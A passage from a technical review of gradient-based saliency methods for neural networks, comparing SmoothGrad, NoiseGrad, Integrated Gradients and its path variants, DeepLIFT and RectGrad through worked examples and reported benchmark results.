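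Their series also fails for ReLU networks, because all the higher derivatives are zero inside a region. In the small network at x₂ = 0.99, it gives the raw score of −3, whereas the true average is −2.08. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise smooth, and rely on theorems about how closely networks and smooth functions can approximate each other. But two functions can be close in value and have completely different slopes, as the rippled line shows by staying within 0.01 of a straight line. Sarpong and Commey's identity needs no higher derivatives and covers ReLU networks.

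The identity does require signed derivatives. Some versions of SmoothGrad take absolute values before averaging, and Sarpong and Commey note that the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model. The difference can reverse a ranking. In

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01·sin(x₂/0.005),

x₁ has a steady slope of 1, and x₂ can never move the output by more than 0.02 in total. With σ = 0.01, the signed average gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score between −0.27 and 0.27. The average of absolute values gives 1 and 1.27, which puts the ripple ahead.

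VarGrad scores each input by the variance of its gradient over the noisy copies, so it measures how unstable each input's gradient is. In this example, x₁ scores zero and x₂ scores about 2. In a linear model every input scores zero, however large its weight, because the gradient never changes. Seo and colleagues therefore describe VarGrad as independent of the gradient, and their series for it contains only higher derivatives.

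Even so, in their examples VarGrad maps generally look better than plain gradient maps and are particularly sparse. If the fluctuations were unrelated to the image's content, a map of how large they are should show only random speckle. The clean VarGrad maps are again visual evidence, but they suggest that the gradient fluctuates most at particular places in the image, which makes it hard to call the fluctuations meaningless.

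### NoiseGrad and the decision boundary

The recommended noise level for SmoothGrad is 10–20%, though a few per cent might be expected to suffice if the method only had to average out fluctuations over imperceptible distances. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues suggest that the higher level helps because SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from around the decision boundary, where the class probability changes fastest. They found that noise at this level significantly lowers the network's accuracy, which means that many noisy copies of the input cross the boundary into another class.

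With two classes, the gradient of the class probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the class scores. This factor is 0.25 at the boundary, where p is 0.5, and 0.0099 where p is 0.99. A copy at the boundary can therefore count about 25 times as much in the average as one the network classifies confidently. Maps of the raw class score, before softmax turns scores into probabilities, don't have this factor, so the boundary account explains much less about them.

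Bykov and colleagues reasoned that moving the boundary should work as well as moving the image. Their method, NoiseGrad, leaves the input unchanged, multiplies each weight of the network by a random number with an average of 1, and averages the gradient maps of the altered networks. They recommend enough noise to reduce the network's accuracy above chance by about 5%, so a ten-class network with 90% accuracy would drop to 86%. They report that ten samples are enough. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input, each at half the usual level.

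They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so the background was unrelated to the class. Localisation is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall on or around the digit, and instability is the largest change in the map under small changes to the input.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.076 |
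| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.015 |

These results fit both the boundary account and the idea that SmoothGrad averages out small fluctuations. Changing the weights shifts both the decision boundary and the borders between linear regions, and Bykov and colleagues show in a two-dimensional example that NoiseGrad smooths the gradient. One could test the two explanations by discarding every noisy copy that the network puts in another class and averaging the gradients of the rest. If the map stayed just as clean, crossing the decision boundary would not be necessary for SmoothGrad to work. Both accounts may also be partly right, since a network's gradient can fluctuate on many scales and wider noise averages over more of them.

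### AdaptGrad and values that no image can have

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, object that the noise SmoothGrad adds pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. The network has never seen such values in training, so its gradients there may be meaningless. With 20% noise and 50 samples on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, every photograph had out-of-range values, and 12.62% of individual pixels were out of range. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the new ones go out of range just as often.

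Their fix, AdaptGrad, published at a 2025 conference, gives each pixel its own noise level. At the recommended setting, σ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer limit, divided by 2.24, which keeps at least 97.5% of the noisy values in range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 0.22 and a pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045. A fully black or white pixel gets no noise, but its score still changes with the noise in other pixels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that AdaptGrad may leave more of the original gradient noise, because only the nearer limit sets the width of the added noise.

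Zhou and colleagues measured the sparseness of the maps, which is how strongly the scores concentrate on a few pixels. On the VGG16 network, the plain gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561, and the methods ranked in the same order on two other networks. SmoothGrad maps were slightly less sparse than the noisy plain-gradient maps they were meant to improve. The differences are small, and Zhou and colleagues concede that such measures judge an explanation only indirectly.

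The AdaptGrad paper also defines the noise that SmoothGrad adds as the probability that a sample goes out of range, which doesn't establish that out-of-range values cause visible scatter. AdaptGrad also uses less noise overall, and its noise would average about 11% of the range for evenly spread pixel values. A comparison with SmoothGrad at 11% would show whether the gain comes from keeping samples in range or just from using less noise.

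### Why second derivatives are no simple cure

Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½·dᵀHd, accounts for the slope's rate of change, but it makes the prediction much worse on the rippled line. Each differentiation multiplies the ripple's amplitude by its frequency, so the second derivative swings between −400 and 400. At the bottom of a ripple, where the slope is 1 and the second derivative is 400, the slope alone gives a predicted rise of 0.1 for a step of 0.1. Adding the second-order term increases the predicted rise to 2.1, while the actual rise is 0.106.

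In a ReLU network the term usually has no effect, because the second derivatives of the class score before softmax are zero everywhere except at the borders between linear regions, where they don't exist. Averaging them over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with the gradient, doesn't help, because random copies almost never land exactly on a border, so the values being averaged are all zero.

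Singla and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, worked with the loss instead, the quantity that training minimises. The loss includes the softmax step, which is curved, and they derived an exact formula for its second derivatives in a ReLU network. With two classes, the matrix is

H = p(1 − p) · g·gᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the difference between the class scores. It is built entirely from the gradient inside the current region and has no information about the borders. It also almost vanishes when the network is confident. Singla and colleagues found that including the second-order term made little difference for most ImageNet images, as the formula would lead one to expect for confident predictions.

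SmoothHess, the method of Torop and colleagues, recovers the bending at the borders by taking the second derivatives of the smoothed network f_σ. Their calculation uses a version of Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian noise, and needs only gradients of the original network:

H_σ(x) = average of ε·∇f(x + ε)ᵀ / σ².

An entry of this matrix is large when the noise in one input correlates with a change in the slope for another. In the small network at x₂ = 0.99, the ordinary second derivative for x₂ is zero. SmoothHess gives 7.9 with noise of 0.1, because the slope rises when x₂ passes 1. With noise of 0.01 it gives 48, so the result can't be interpreted without the noise level.

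An older approach replaces every ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus and differentiates the altered network. Torop and colleagues compared it with SmoothHess on a function whose interaction between two inputs is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. A method that treats all directions equally should give the average, 2.5, at the origin. SmoothHess gave this value at all but the smallest noise levels, while SoftPlus gave it at almost none of its settings. In the prediction test on CIFAR-10, adding the SmoothHess term to SmoothGrad reduced the squared error about thirteenfold at a distance of 0.25 and fourfold at a distance of 1. But SmoothGrad alone was more effective in attacks of length 1, possibly because the network is too complex over that distance for a quadratic approximation.

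SmoothHess takes a lot of computation for large inputs because it scores every pair of input values. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 23 billion pairs. Torop and colleagues also tried it on breath recordings, using a network that predicts how much air a patient can exhale in one second. In a recording interrupted by coughing, the first half-second interacted most strongly with the moments when the cough stopped the airflow. In a recording without early coughing, the interactions were weaker and came later. The result is plausible because coughing affects this measurement, but nobody knows the true interactions in the network, and the comparison covers only two recordings.

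## The view that saturation hides the inputs that matter

SmoothGrad can't help when the output is flat throughout the neighbourhood of an input. The one-unit network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) levels off at x = 1, so when σ is 0.2, practically every noisy copy of x = 2 has a gradient of zero, and SmoothGrad gives x a score of about zero. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. IG multiplies this by the distance of 2 to give x a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output from 0 to 1.

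On this view, the inputs that decided a prediction can have tiny gradients because their effect on the output has saturated, so small changes to them barely alter it. The map then mostly shows sensitivity to the other inputs.

### Saturation in a trained network

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for saturation in GoogleNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They multiplied every pixel value in a photograph by a factor α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the full photograph). For all thirty randomly chosen photographs, the probability of the top class levelled off before α reached 1, in most cases at about α = 0.2. The pre-softmax class scores and the hidden layers levelled off too.

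Sundararajan and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on the pixels with high gradients. The network had classified one photograph as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the bright pixels in the gradient map lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. This is good evidence that the network didn't need those areas, though it concerns a single photograph. The gradient map of the altered image was still brightest outside the camera.

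Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that saturation is a by-product of successful training, because gradients for useful features shrink once the network has learned them well and the input lies far from the decision boundary. Saturation doesn't seem to affect every task. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on handwritten digits, and concluded that saturation is uncommon there.

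### Flat outputs and flat hidden units

Saturation of the final output doesn't change which inputs rank highest. Suppose a network computes y = 3x₁ + x₂ and turns it into a probability p with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−y)). The sigmoid's slope, the same p(1 − p) as in the decision-boundary account of SmoothGrad, multiplies the derivative of y with respect to every input. At (2, 1), y is 7, p is 0.9991 and the slope is 0.00091, so the scores shrink from 3 and 1 to 0.0027 and 0.0009, but the first is still three times the second.

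With many classes and a softmax, the same factor multiplies the gradient of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A map of this gradient can rank inputs differently from a gradient map of the raw class score, because the log-odds also depend on the competing classes. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) obtain this factor for the raw class score only by ignoring the terms for the other classes.

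A flat output does make scores hard to compare between examples. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂, using (0, 0) as the reference input. At (50, 0), x₁ is credited with the whole rise in probability from 0.5 to nearly 1. At (100, 100), x₁ and x₂ split the same rise equally, so x₁ scores only 0.25 although its value has doubled. The researchers recommend explaining the value before the sigmoid.

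Saturation in separate hidden units can reverse the ranking. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·[1 − ReLU(1 − x₁)] + 0.1·x₂.

At (2, 2) the output is 3.2, of which x₁ contributed 3 and x₂ contributed 0.2. But the unit that responds to x₁ has saturated, so the gradient is (0, 0.1) and the map highlights only x₂, even though x₁ contributed most of the output.

Display software then magnifies whatever is left, because it usually scales each map to its own largest score. Suppose an object's pixels have derivatives of about 1 and the background has random derivatives of about 0.01. The background is invisible in the scaled map. If the units that detect the object saturate and its derivatives fall to 0.005 while the background's stay the same, the background becomes twice as bright as the object. A saturated sigmoid at the end of the network shrinks every derivative by the same factor, which scaling undoes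 exactly, so it can't produce scatter by itself unless the derivatives become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues tested a language model that shows such a change in ranking. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient scores were 0.0054 for "claimed" and −0.0009 for "more", whereas IG gave 0.19 and 0.66. A factor that shrinks all the gradients equally can't reorder the words, so the change must come from elsewhere in the model.

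Perturbation methods can also miss saturated inputs. In a network from Shrikumar and colleagues, equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), either input alone can bring the output to 1. At (1, 1), setting one input to zero leaves the output at 1, so a method that removes inputs one at a time gives both a score of zero, while IG gives each 0.5.

### How Integrated Gradients works

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the score of input i, for an actual input x and a reference input x′, as

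IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input. Each small step changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of the derivative times the distance that the input moves. Adding up the steps gives the total change, so

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

In the network with the reversed ranking, a reference of (0, 0) gives scores of 3 and 0.2, which add up to the output of 3.2.

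In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced points. For the one-unit network at x = 2, five points give a score of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. The paper reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points. The paper recommends checking the sum and adding points if the error is too large.

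The sum property fixes the total score but not each input's share of it. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the straight path gives x₁ the whole score of 1 because x₁ is always the smaller value. A path that raises x₁ to 1 first and then raises x₂ to 3 gives the whole score to x₂. Averaging over both orders of raising the inputs gives each one 0.5, and the paper concedes that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective. It argues for the straight path because no other single path always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have the same values.

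Early tests on photographs favoured IG. Sundararajan and colleagues found that, in 82 of 100 images, IG placed a larger share of its scores inside a hand-drawn box around the object than the plain gradient did. However, IG also multiplies its averaged gradient by the input's distance from the reference, which here is the pixel value.

Gradient times input has the same factor as integrated gradients (IG), so comparing these two is fairer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, did so on three networks and three sets of photographs. They added pixels in order of their scores, separately removed them in the same order, and subtracted the network's average confidence during removal from its average confidence during addition. IG did better in all nine combinations, for instance with 0.159 against 0.104 for ResNet18 on ImageNet.

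### The reference input

An IG score compares an input with its reference value, so an input that equals its reference always scores zero. Suppose a model predicts the heating a house needs as ReLU(10 − x), where x is the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius. At 0 °C it predicts 10 units. With a reference of 0 °C, the temperature scores zero, although it is the only input. With a reference of 20 °C, at which the model predicts no heating, it scores 10. Converting the data to Fahrenheit and keeping a reference of zero would give −17.8, because 0 °F is much colder than 0 °C and the model would predict 27.8 units there. Each score is correct for its own reference, but the zero and the negative score would mislead somebody who wants to know why the heating is on.

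*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises choosing a reference with an output near zero. The reference should also contain no signal, because an adversarial example can have an output near zero while still showing a recognisable object. For photographs, a black image and an image of pure noise both qualify, and the black one may give cleaner edges.

Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025) point out in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* that zero can have a definite meaning in medical data, since a laboratory value of zero may indicate a particular illness. In market data, zero may be the return on a day when the price didn't change.

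Expected Gradients computes IG against many references drawn from the data, rather than a single one, and averages the results. The scores then add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the data. If the heating data contained equal numbers of days at 0, 10 and 20 °C, the temperature of a day at 0 °C would score 0, 10 and 10 against these references, or 6.7 on average. Langbein and colleagues adapted the method, as GradSHAP(t), to models that predict how long patients survive. They report that it balances speed and accuracy better than two perturbation methods, SurvSHAP(t) and SurvLIME. This supports the method's efficiency but doesn't establish that averaging over references removes scatter.

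### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also uses a reference but needs no path. It runs the network on the reference and on the actual input and records how much each unit changes. In the backward pass, its basic rule replaces a unit's derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the one-unit network, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5, although the derivative at the actual input is zero. As a result, x again gets a score of 1.

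DeepLIFT therefore needs only one backward pass, whereas IG needs dozens, but DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. For positive inputs, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) always have the same output. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both because it depends only on the function. For a reader who wants to know how the model behaves, the difference between the DeepLIFT scores is an artefact of the network's implementation.

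### The path brings noise of its own

IG's path passes through the region where the output rises, but much of the path lies where the output is flat. To measure how much the flat part matters, Miglani and colleagues split the path for each of 2,500 ImageNet photographs at the point where the class score had completed 90% of its rise, and computed a separate IG map for each part.

The masking test used to compare the maps blacks out the highest-scoring pixels and, separately, the lowest-scoring ones. Its score is the area between the two resulting curves of the network's output. A larger area means a better ranking, and zero means blacking out either group has the same effect.

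| Network | Flat part's share of the path | Total size of scores, flat part relative to rising part | Masking test: rising part | Masking test: whole path | Masking test: flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72% | 2.5 times | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 62% | 1.8 times | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 51% | 1.8 times | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

The flat part accounts for only a tenth of the change in the class score, yet its attribution scores have a larger total magnitude because positive and negative scores cancel. For f = 5·(x₁ − x₂), a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the output stays at zero along the whole path, but IG gives scores of 5 and −5. *IG2* (2024) describes this geometrically, as the gradient and the path pointing in dissimilar directions on a flat stretch. Checking the sum property doesn't reveal such scores because they add nothing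 to the sum.

These results also help to separate saturation from the explanation behind SmoothGrad, which is that averaging smooths out rapid fluctuations in the gradient. IG averages gradients over a path, so it could beat the plain gradient even if saturation played no role. But Miglani and colleagues used 200 points per path, and for Inception-v3 about 144 of them lay on the flat part. Averaging the gradients at these points gave a much worse ranking than averaging the 56 or so from the rising part. So it must matter where on the path the gradients are taken, as well as how many are averaged.

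Keeping only the rising part improved the ranking over ordinary IG by 11% to 17% and made the maps somewhat more stable. The gain is modest, and the flat part still carries some information, since its ranking scores well above zero. The masking test also sets pixels to the value that IG used as its reference, so it may suit IG better than other methods. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also treats gradients from the flat part as low quality, and looks for a way to concentrate the calculation where the output changes.

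Another suspected source of noise is that the points along the path are unrealistic inputs. A dimmed photograph is still a photograph, but a molecule cannot contain half an atom. Sundararajan and colleagues were not very worried by this, because the network treats its inputs as continuous numbers anyway.

The comparison by Kim, Lee and colleagues suggests that using realistic images along the path makes little difference. It includes two methods, EIG and MIG, that route the path through a generative model so that the intermediate images resemble real ones. On ImageNet with ResNet18, they scored 0.150 and 0.160, compared with 0.159 for ordinary IG, and the differences were just as small on the other two networks. The generative model may not have produced very realistic images, so the result is not conclusive.

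### Changing the path

Guided IG is designed to avoid noisy gradients along the path. At each step, it computes the gradient, selects the inputs with the smallest derivatives in absolute value, and moves only those closer to their actual values. Each move adds the derivative times the distance moved to an input's score, so inputs move when this adds little. The scores must still sum to the total change in the output, so the inputs that matter must eventually receive their share.

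The path can be much longer than a straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives an upper limit of √N times the straight line's length for N inputs, or about 388 times for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph. Each step also depends on the one before, so a computer can't process the steps for one photograph in parallel.

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, so large shapes appear before fine texture. This changes both the reference and the path. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that the resulting maps tend to emphasise edges and outlines.

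Their own method, Spectral IG, published in May 2026, keeps the ordinary black reference but also adds coarse structure first. It treats the difference between the photograph and the reference as a table of numbers and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of patterns. Each pattern is the product of one column and one row, multiplied by a weight σ that gives its strength. Strong patterns mostly describe large shapes, and weak ones fine detail and noise.

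Ordinary IG fades in all the patterns at the same rate. Spectral IG fades in pattern i over a stretch of the path of length ω, starting at

sᵢ = (1 − ω)·(1 − σᵢ/σ₁),

where σ₁ is the largest weight. At the recommended ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern appears between α = 0 and 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between about 0.6 and 1. Setting ω to 1 gives ordinary IG.

These are the ImageNet results from the test in which Kim, Lee and colleagues add and remove pixels, where higher is better:

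| Method | What it changes | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | – | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | Path | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | Path and reference | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | Order in which detail enters | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG took only 16% longer than ordinary IG. It came first in seven of the nine combinations of network and data set. With ResNet18, Blur IG beat it on photographs of pets, and Blur IG and another path method beat it on flowers.

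The advantage of the older methods is less certain. Guided IG did worse than ordinary IG on two of the three networks with the pet photographs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports tests on six other networks. In these tests, removing the pixels that Guided IG ranked highest lowered the network's confidence less than removing those that ordinary IG ranked highest. When the test added pixels instead, Blur IG beat ordinary IG on only three of the six networks. The two papers used different networks and testing procedures, so their results don't yet support a general ranking of the path methods. The second paper also argues that Guided IG discards information along with noise when it avoids steep gradients.

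Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument for the ordering is about how well a few patterns reconstruct the photograph, and doesn't guarantee a more faithful explanation. In a pilot study on text, Spectral IG came close to ordinary IG only when ω was large, and a large ω makes the two methods nearly the same. The ordering could also be a poor choice for a time series in which one variable swings widely but the prediction depends on another that varies much less, because the second variable would enter the path late.

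### Changing the weights

IDGI, short for Important Direction Gradient Integration, can keep the straight path but divides each change in the output differently. If the output changes by δf in one step and the gradient is g, input i receives

gᵢ² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) · δf.

The shares add up to one, so the sum property still holds. On flat stretches δf is close to zero, so large opposing gradients no longer produce large scores. This directly addresses the problem Miglani and colleagues measured.

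IDGI beat ordinary IG on all six networks tested, both when the test added the highest-scoring pixels and when it removed them. On ResNet101, for example, IDGI scored 0.492 and ordinary IG scored 0.395 when the test added pixels. The paper proposes a competing method, entropy-regularised IG, which evens out IDGI's shares by an adjustable amount, so there was no obvious incentive to favour IDGI.

However, the IDGI formula no longer includes how far each input is from its reference. For f = x₁ + x₂, a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), ordinary IG gives scores of 1 and 0. IDGI gives 0.5 to each, although x₂ equals its reference. In the earlier example of two sensors, where the model subtracts a disturbance of 5 from a reading of 6, ordinary IG gives 6 and −5, and IDGI gives 0.5 and 0.5. IDGI removes the large opposing scores but gives half of the credit to the sensor that contains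 no signal.

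## The view that training and network design put the noise there

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients leave the trained network unchanged and average its gradients over several inputs. Other researchers look for the cause of the noise in the network's design and training. The proposed causes include the features that the network's units let through, randomness in training, and directions of the input space where there is no training data. The remedies change the backward pass or the training.

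### Irrelevant features that pass through the units

In a ReLU network, a pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if every layer has at least one active unit that responds to that part of the image. If the early layers did not respond to the background, the background would be blank in the saliency map. Kim and colleagues propose that units in ordinary networks pass on background features about as readily as object features, and that the gradient flows back through the same units.

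Besides the random-patch experiment, they tested this with what they call feature-map occlusion. They took 100 CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly, ten from each class, and marked which pixels belonged to the object. They then blanked out a growing number of activations in the network's intermediate layers, in random order, either only at background positions or only at object positions. At each stage they measured the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Averaged over 50 random orders, blanking out object activations affected this margin more than blanking out background activations did.

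The experiment shows that the network depends more on its object activations than on its background activations. The argument also claims that units let both kinds of feature through about equally often, but Kim and colleagues based this on pictures of the activations and left the counting to later work. An active unit is also necessary but not sufficient for a nonzero gradient. If the later layers gave the background no weight, its gradient would be zero even with all its units active.

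Kim and colleagues also suggest how a small background gradient could become a bright one. They displayed the gradient at successive layers of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, and saw weak background scores near the output grow on the way back to the pixels. Backpropagation multiplies at every layer, so they describe the growth as exponential. The object's gradient is multiplied too, so the background can catch up only if its factors are larger. If the background gradient starts at 1% of the object's and its factor is 1.5 times as large at each layer, it overtakes after 12 layers. The pictures are consistent with such a difference but don't measure it.

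### What is left of the random start

Training begins from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs of the same program produce two different networks. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much this matters for saliency maps. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All of them reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy on validation images. For each image they computed the average map μ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation σ at each pixel, and took the ratio

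SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. For the plain gradient, the ratio averaged 0.59, so the part that varied from network to network was 70% larger than the part they shared. If the variation is independent between networks, the expected overlap between two networks' maps is SNR²/(1 + SNR²), or about a quarter, where 1 would mean identical maps. In one hand-picked case, a photograph with a golf ball, the area that a single network's map highlighted hardly overlapped with the average map at all.

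These are the ratios on Imagenette for several methods and networks. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
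| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GradCAM | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Smoothing over inputs did not reduce the differences between networks in this test, so this variation is separate from the rapid local fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages out. The VGG19 networks used smooth units instead of ReLU and their maps still varied, so ReLU's sharp corner can't be the whole cause. GradCAM's maps were the most consistent across networks, but they have low resolution and no negative scores, which limits how much they can differ.

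Averaging the maps of many separately trained networks divides the random part by the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise the ratio by a factor of about 5.5 and 50 networks by about 7. For the plain gradient on ResNet18, 30 networks raise it from 0.59 to 3.2. The averaged maps are visibly cleaner, but they require 30 training runs.

"Initialisation noise" is a somewhat misleading name for what Woerl and colleagues found. When they gave all the networks the same starting weights and kept the other random parts of training, the ratio rose from 0.69 to only 0.83. Much of the variation must therefore come from the order of the training data and other random steps. The training schedule was not the cause, since a slower, more conventional one gave a ratio of 0.79. In further tests on small networks, wider layers made the maps more alike and extra depth made them less alike.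 Adding ReLU units or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small area, had the greatest effect, lowering the ratio sharply.

The variation between networks does not make a single map inaccurate for its own network. Woerl and colleagues think that part of the variation reflects real differences in which features of a class the networks use, such as different parts of a dog. Averaging the maps hides these differences. The averaged map is the gradient map of an ensemble that averages the networks' class scores, just as SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed network. It suits a scientist who wants to learn which features of a tissue sample predict tumour growth, regardless of the network, but a hospital that runs one of the 30 networks still needs that network's own map.

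### Slopes that no data constrain

Part of the random start can survive for a simple reason, which Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) identify in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*. Their networks read DNA. At each position of the sequence, the input consists of four numbers, one each for the bases A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others. The four numbers therefore always satisfy

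x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1.

For any model f and constant c, adding c·(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to f doesn't change its predictions on real sequences, because the added term is zero for all of them. Accuracy on training and test data therefore stays the same, but the gradient increases by c in all four entries. The data don't determine c, much as they don't determine the weight of an input that never varies.

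The correction removes the part of the gradient that points out of the plane of valid inputs. The direction perpendicular to this plane, scaled to length 1, is n = ½·(1, 1, 1, 1). For a gradient G at one position, the perpendicular part is (G·n)n. Since G·n is half the sum of the four entries, each entry of (G·n)n is a quarter of the sum, which is their mean μ. So

G_corrected = G − (G·n)n = (G_A − μ, G_C − μ, G_G − μ, G_T − μ).

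Suppose the gradient at a position with base C is (4, 2, 2, 0). The uncorrected score of C is 2, which makes the position look important. Subtracting the mean, 2, gives a corrected gradient of (2, 0, 0, −2), so C scores zero. A mutation from C to A lowers x_C by 1 and raises x_A by 1, so the predicted change in the output is 4 − 2 = 2 before the correction and 2 − 0 = 2 after it. The correction doesn't change the difference between any two components of the gradient, and a mutation can reveal only these differences.

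In networks trained on artificial sequences with planted patterns, the gradient pointed more than 30° out of the plane at 20–40% of positions, more than 45° at 10–20%, and more than 60° at 5–15%. Random directions in four dimensions would give about 39%, 18% and 6%, counting both sides of the plane. So the out-of-plane part is about as large as chance would make it. It was larger when the random starting weights were larger, as expected if training leaves that part of the gradient unconstrained.

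Majdandzic and colleagues trained each of their network designs 50 times from different random starts. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted patterns for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients. Nobody knows the right map for real DNA, so they used the average map of 50 networks as a substitute. The correction helped there too at positions with large angles. The improvement is often subtle in individual maps, and they chose many of their published examples because the correction made the pattern stand out.

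The method needs one line of code and no retraining, but it depends on knowing the equation for the valid inputs. If a forecasting model encodes the day of the week as seven zeros and ones, those inputs satisfy the same kind of equation, and subtracting the mean works there too. Photographs probably also fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, but nobody can write down the boundaries of that part. A perturbation method that swaps one base for another doesn't need the correction because it produces only valid inputs.

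### RectGrad and Guided Backpropagation

If irrelevant features cause the noise by passing through the units, one remedy is to block them on the way back. Kim and colleagues' method, RectGrad, does this in every layer. Let a be a unit's activation in the forward pass and R the gradient that reaches the unit from the layer above. The product a·R estimates how much the unit contributed to the output. RectGrad passes R on only if this contribution exceeds a threshold τ:

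R_new = R if a·R > τ, and 0 otherwise.

At the input, it multiplies the result by the pixel values and drops negative products. Several other methods differ from it only in the condition for passing R through a ReLU unit:

| Method | Condition for passing R |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | a > 0 |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | a > 0 and R > 0 |
| RectGrad | a·R > τ |

Guided Backpropagation is the special case of RectGrad with τ = 0. A ReLU unit never has a negative activation, so a·R is positive exactly when both a and R are positive. With that threshold, RectGrad gives the same map as Guided Backpropagation times the input, again without the negative products.

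Kim and colleagues give an example of four units with activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives contributions of 3, 20, −100 and 0. The plain gradient passes through the first three units. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the third, because its gradient is negative. RectGrad with a threshold of 10 keeps only the unit that contributed 20, so it drops the third unit even though that unit has the largest effect on the output. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so an explanation should show the units that raised the score. When they tried keeping large negative contributions in the lower layers, the maps often highlighted the background.

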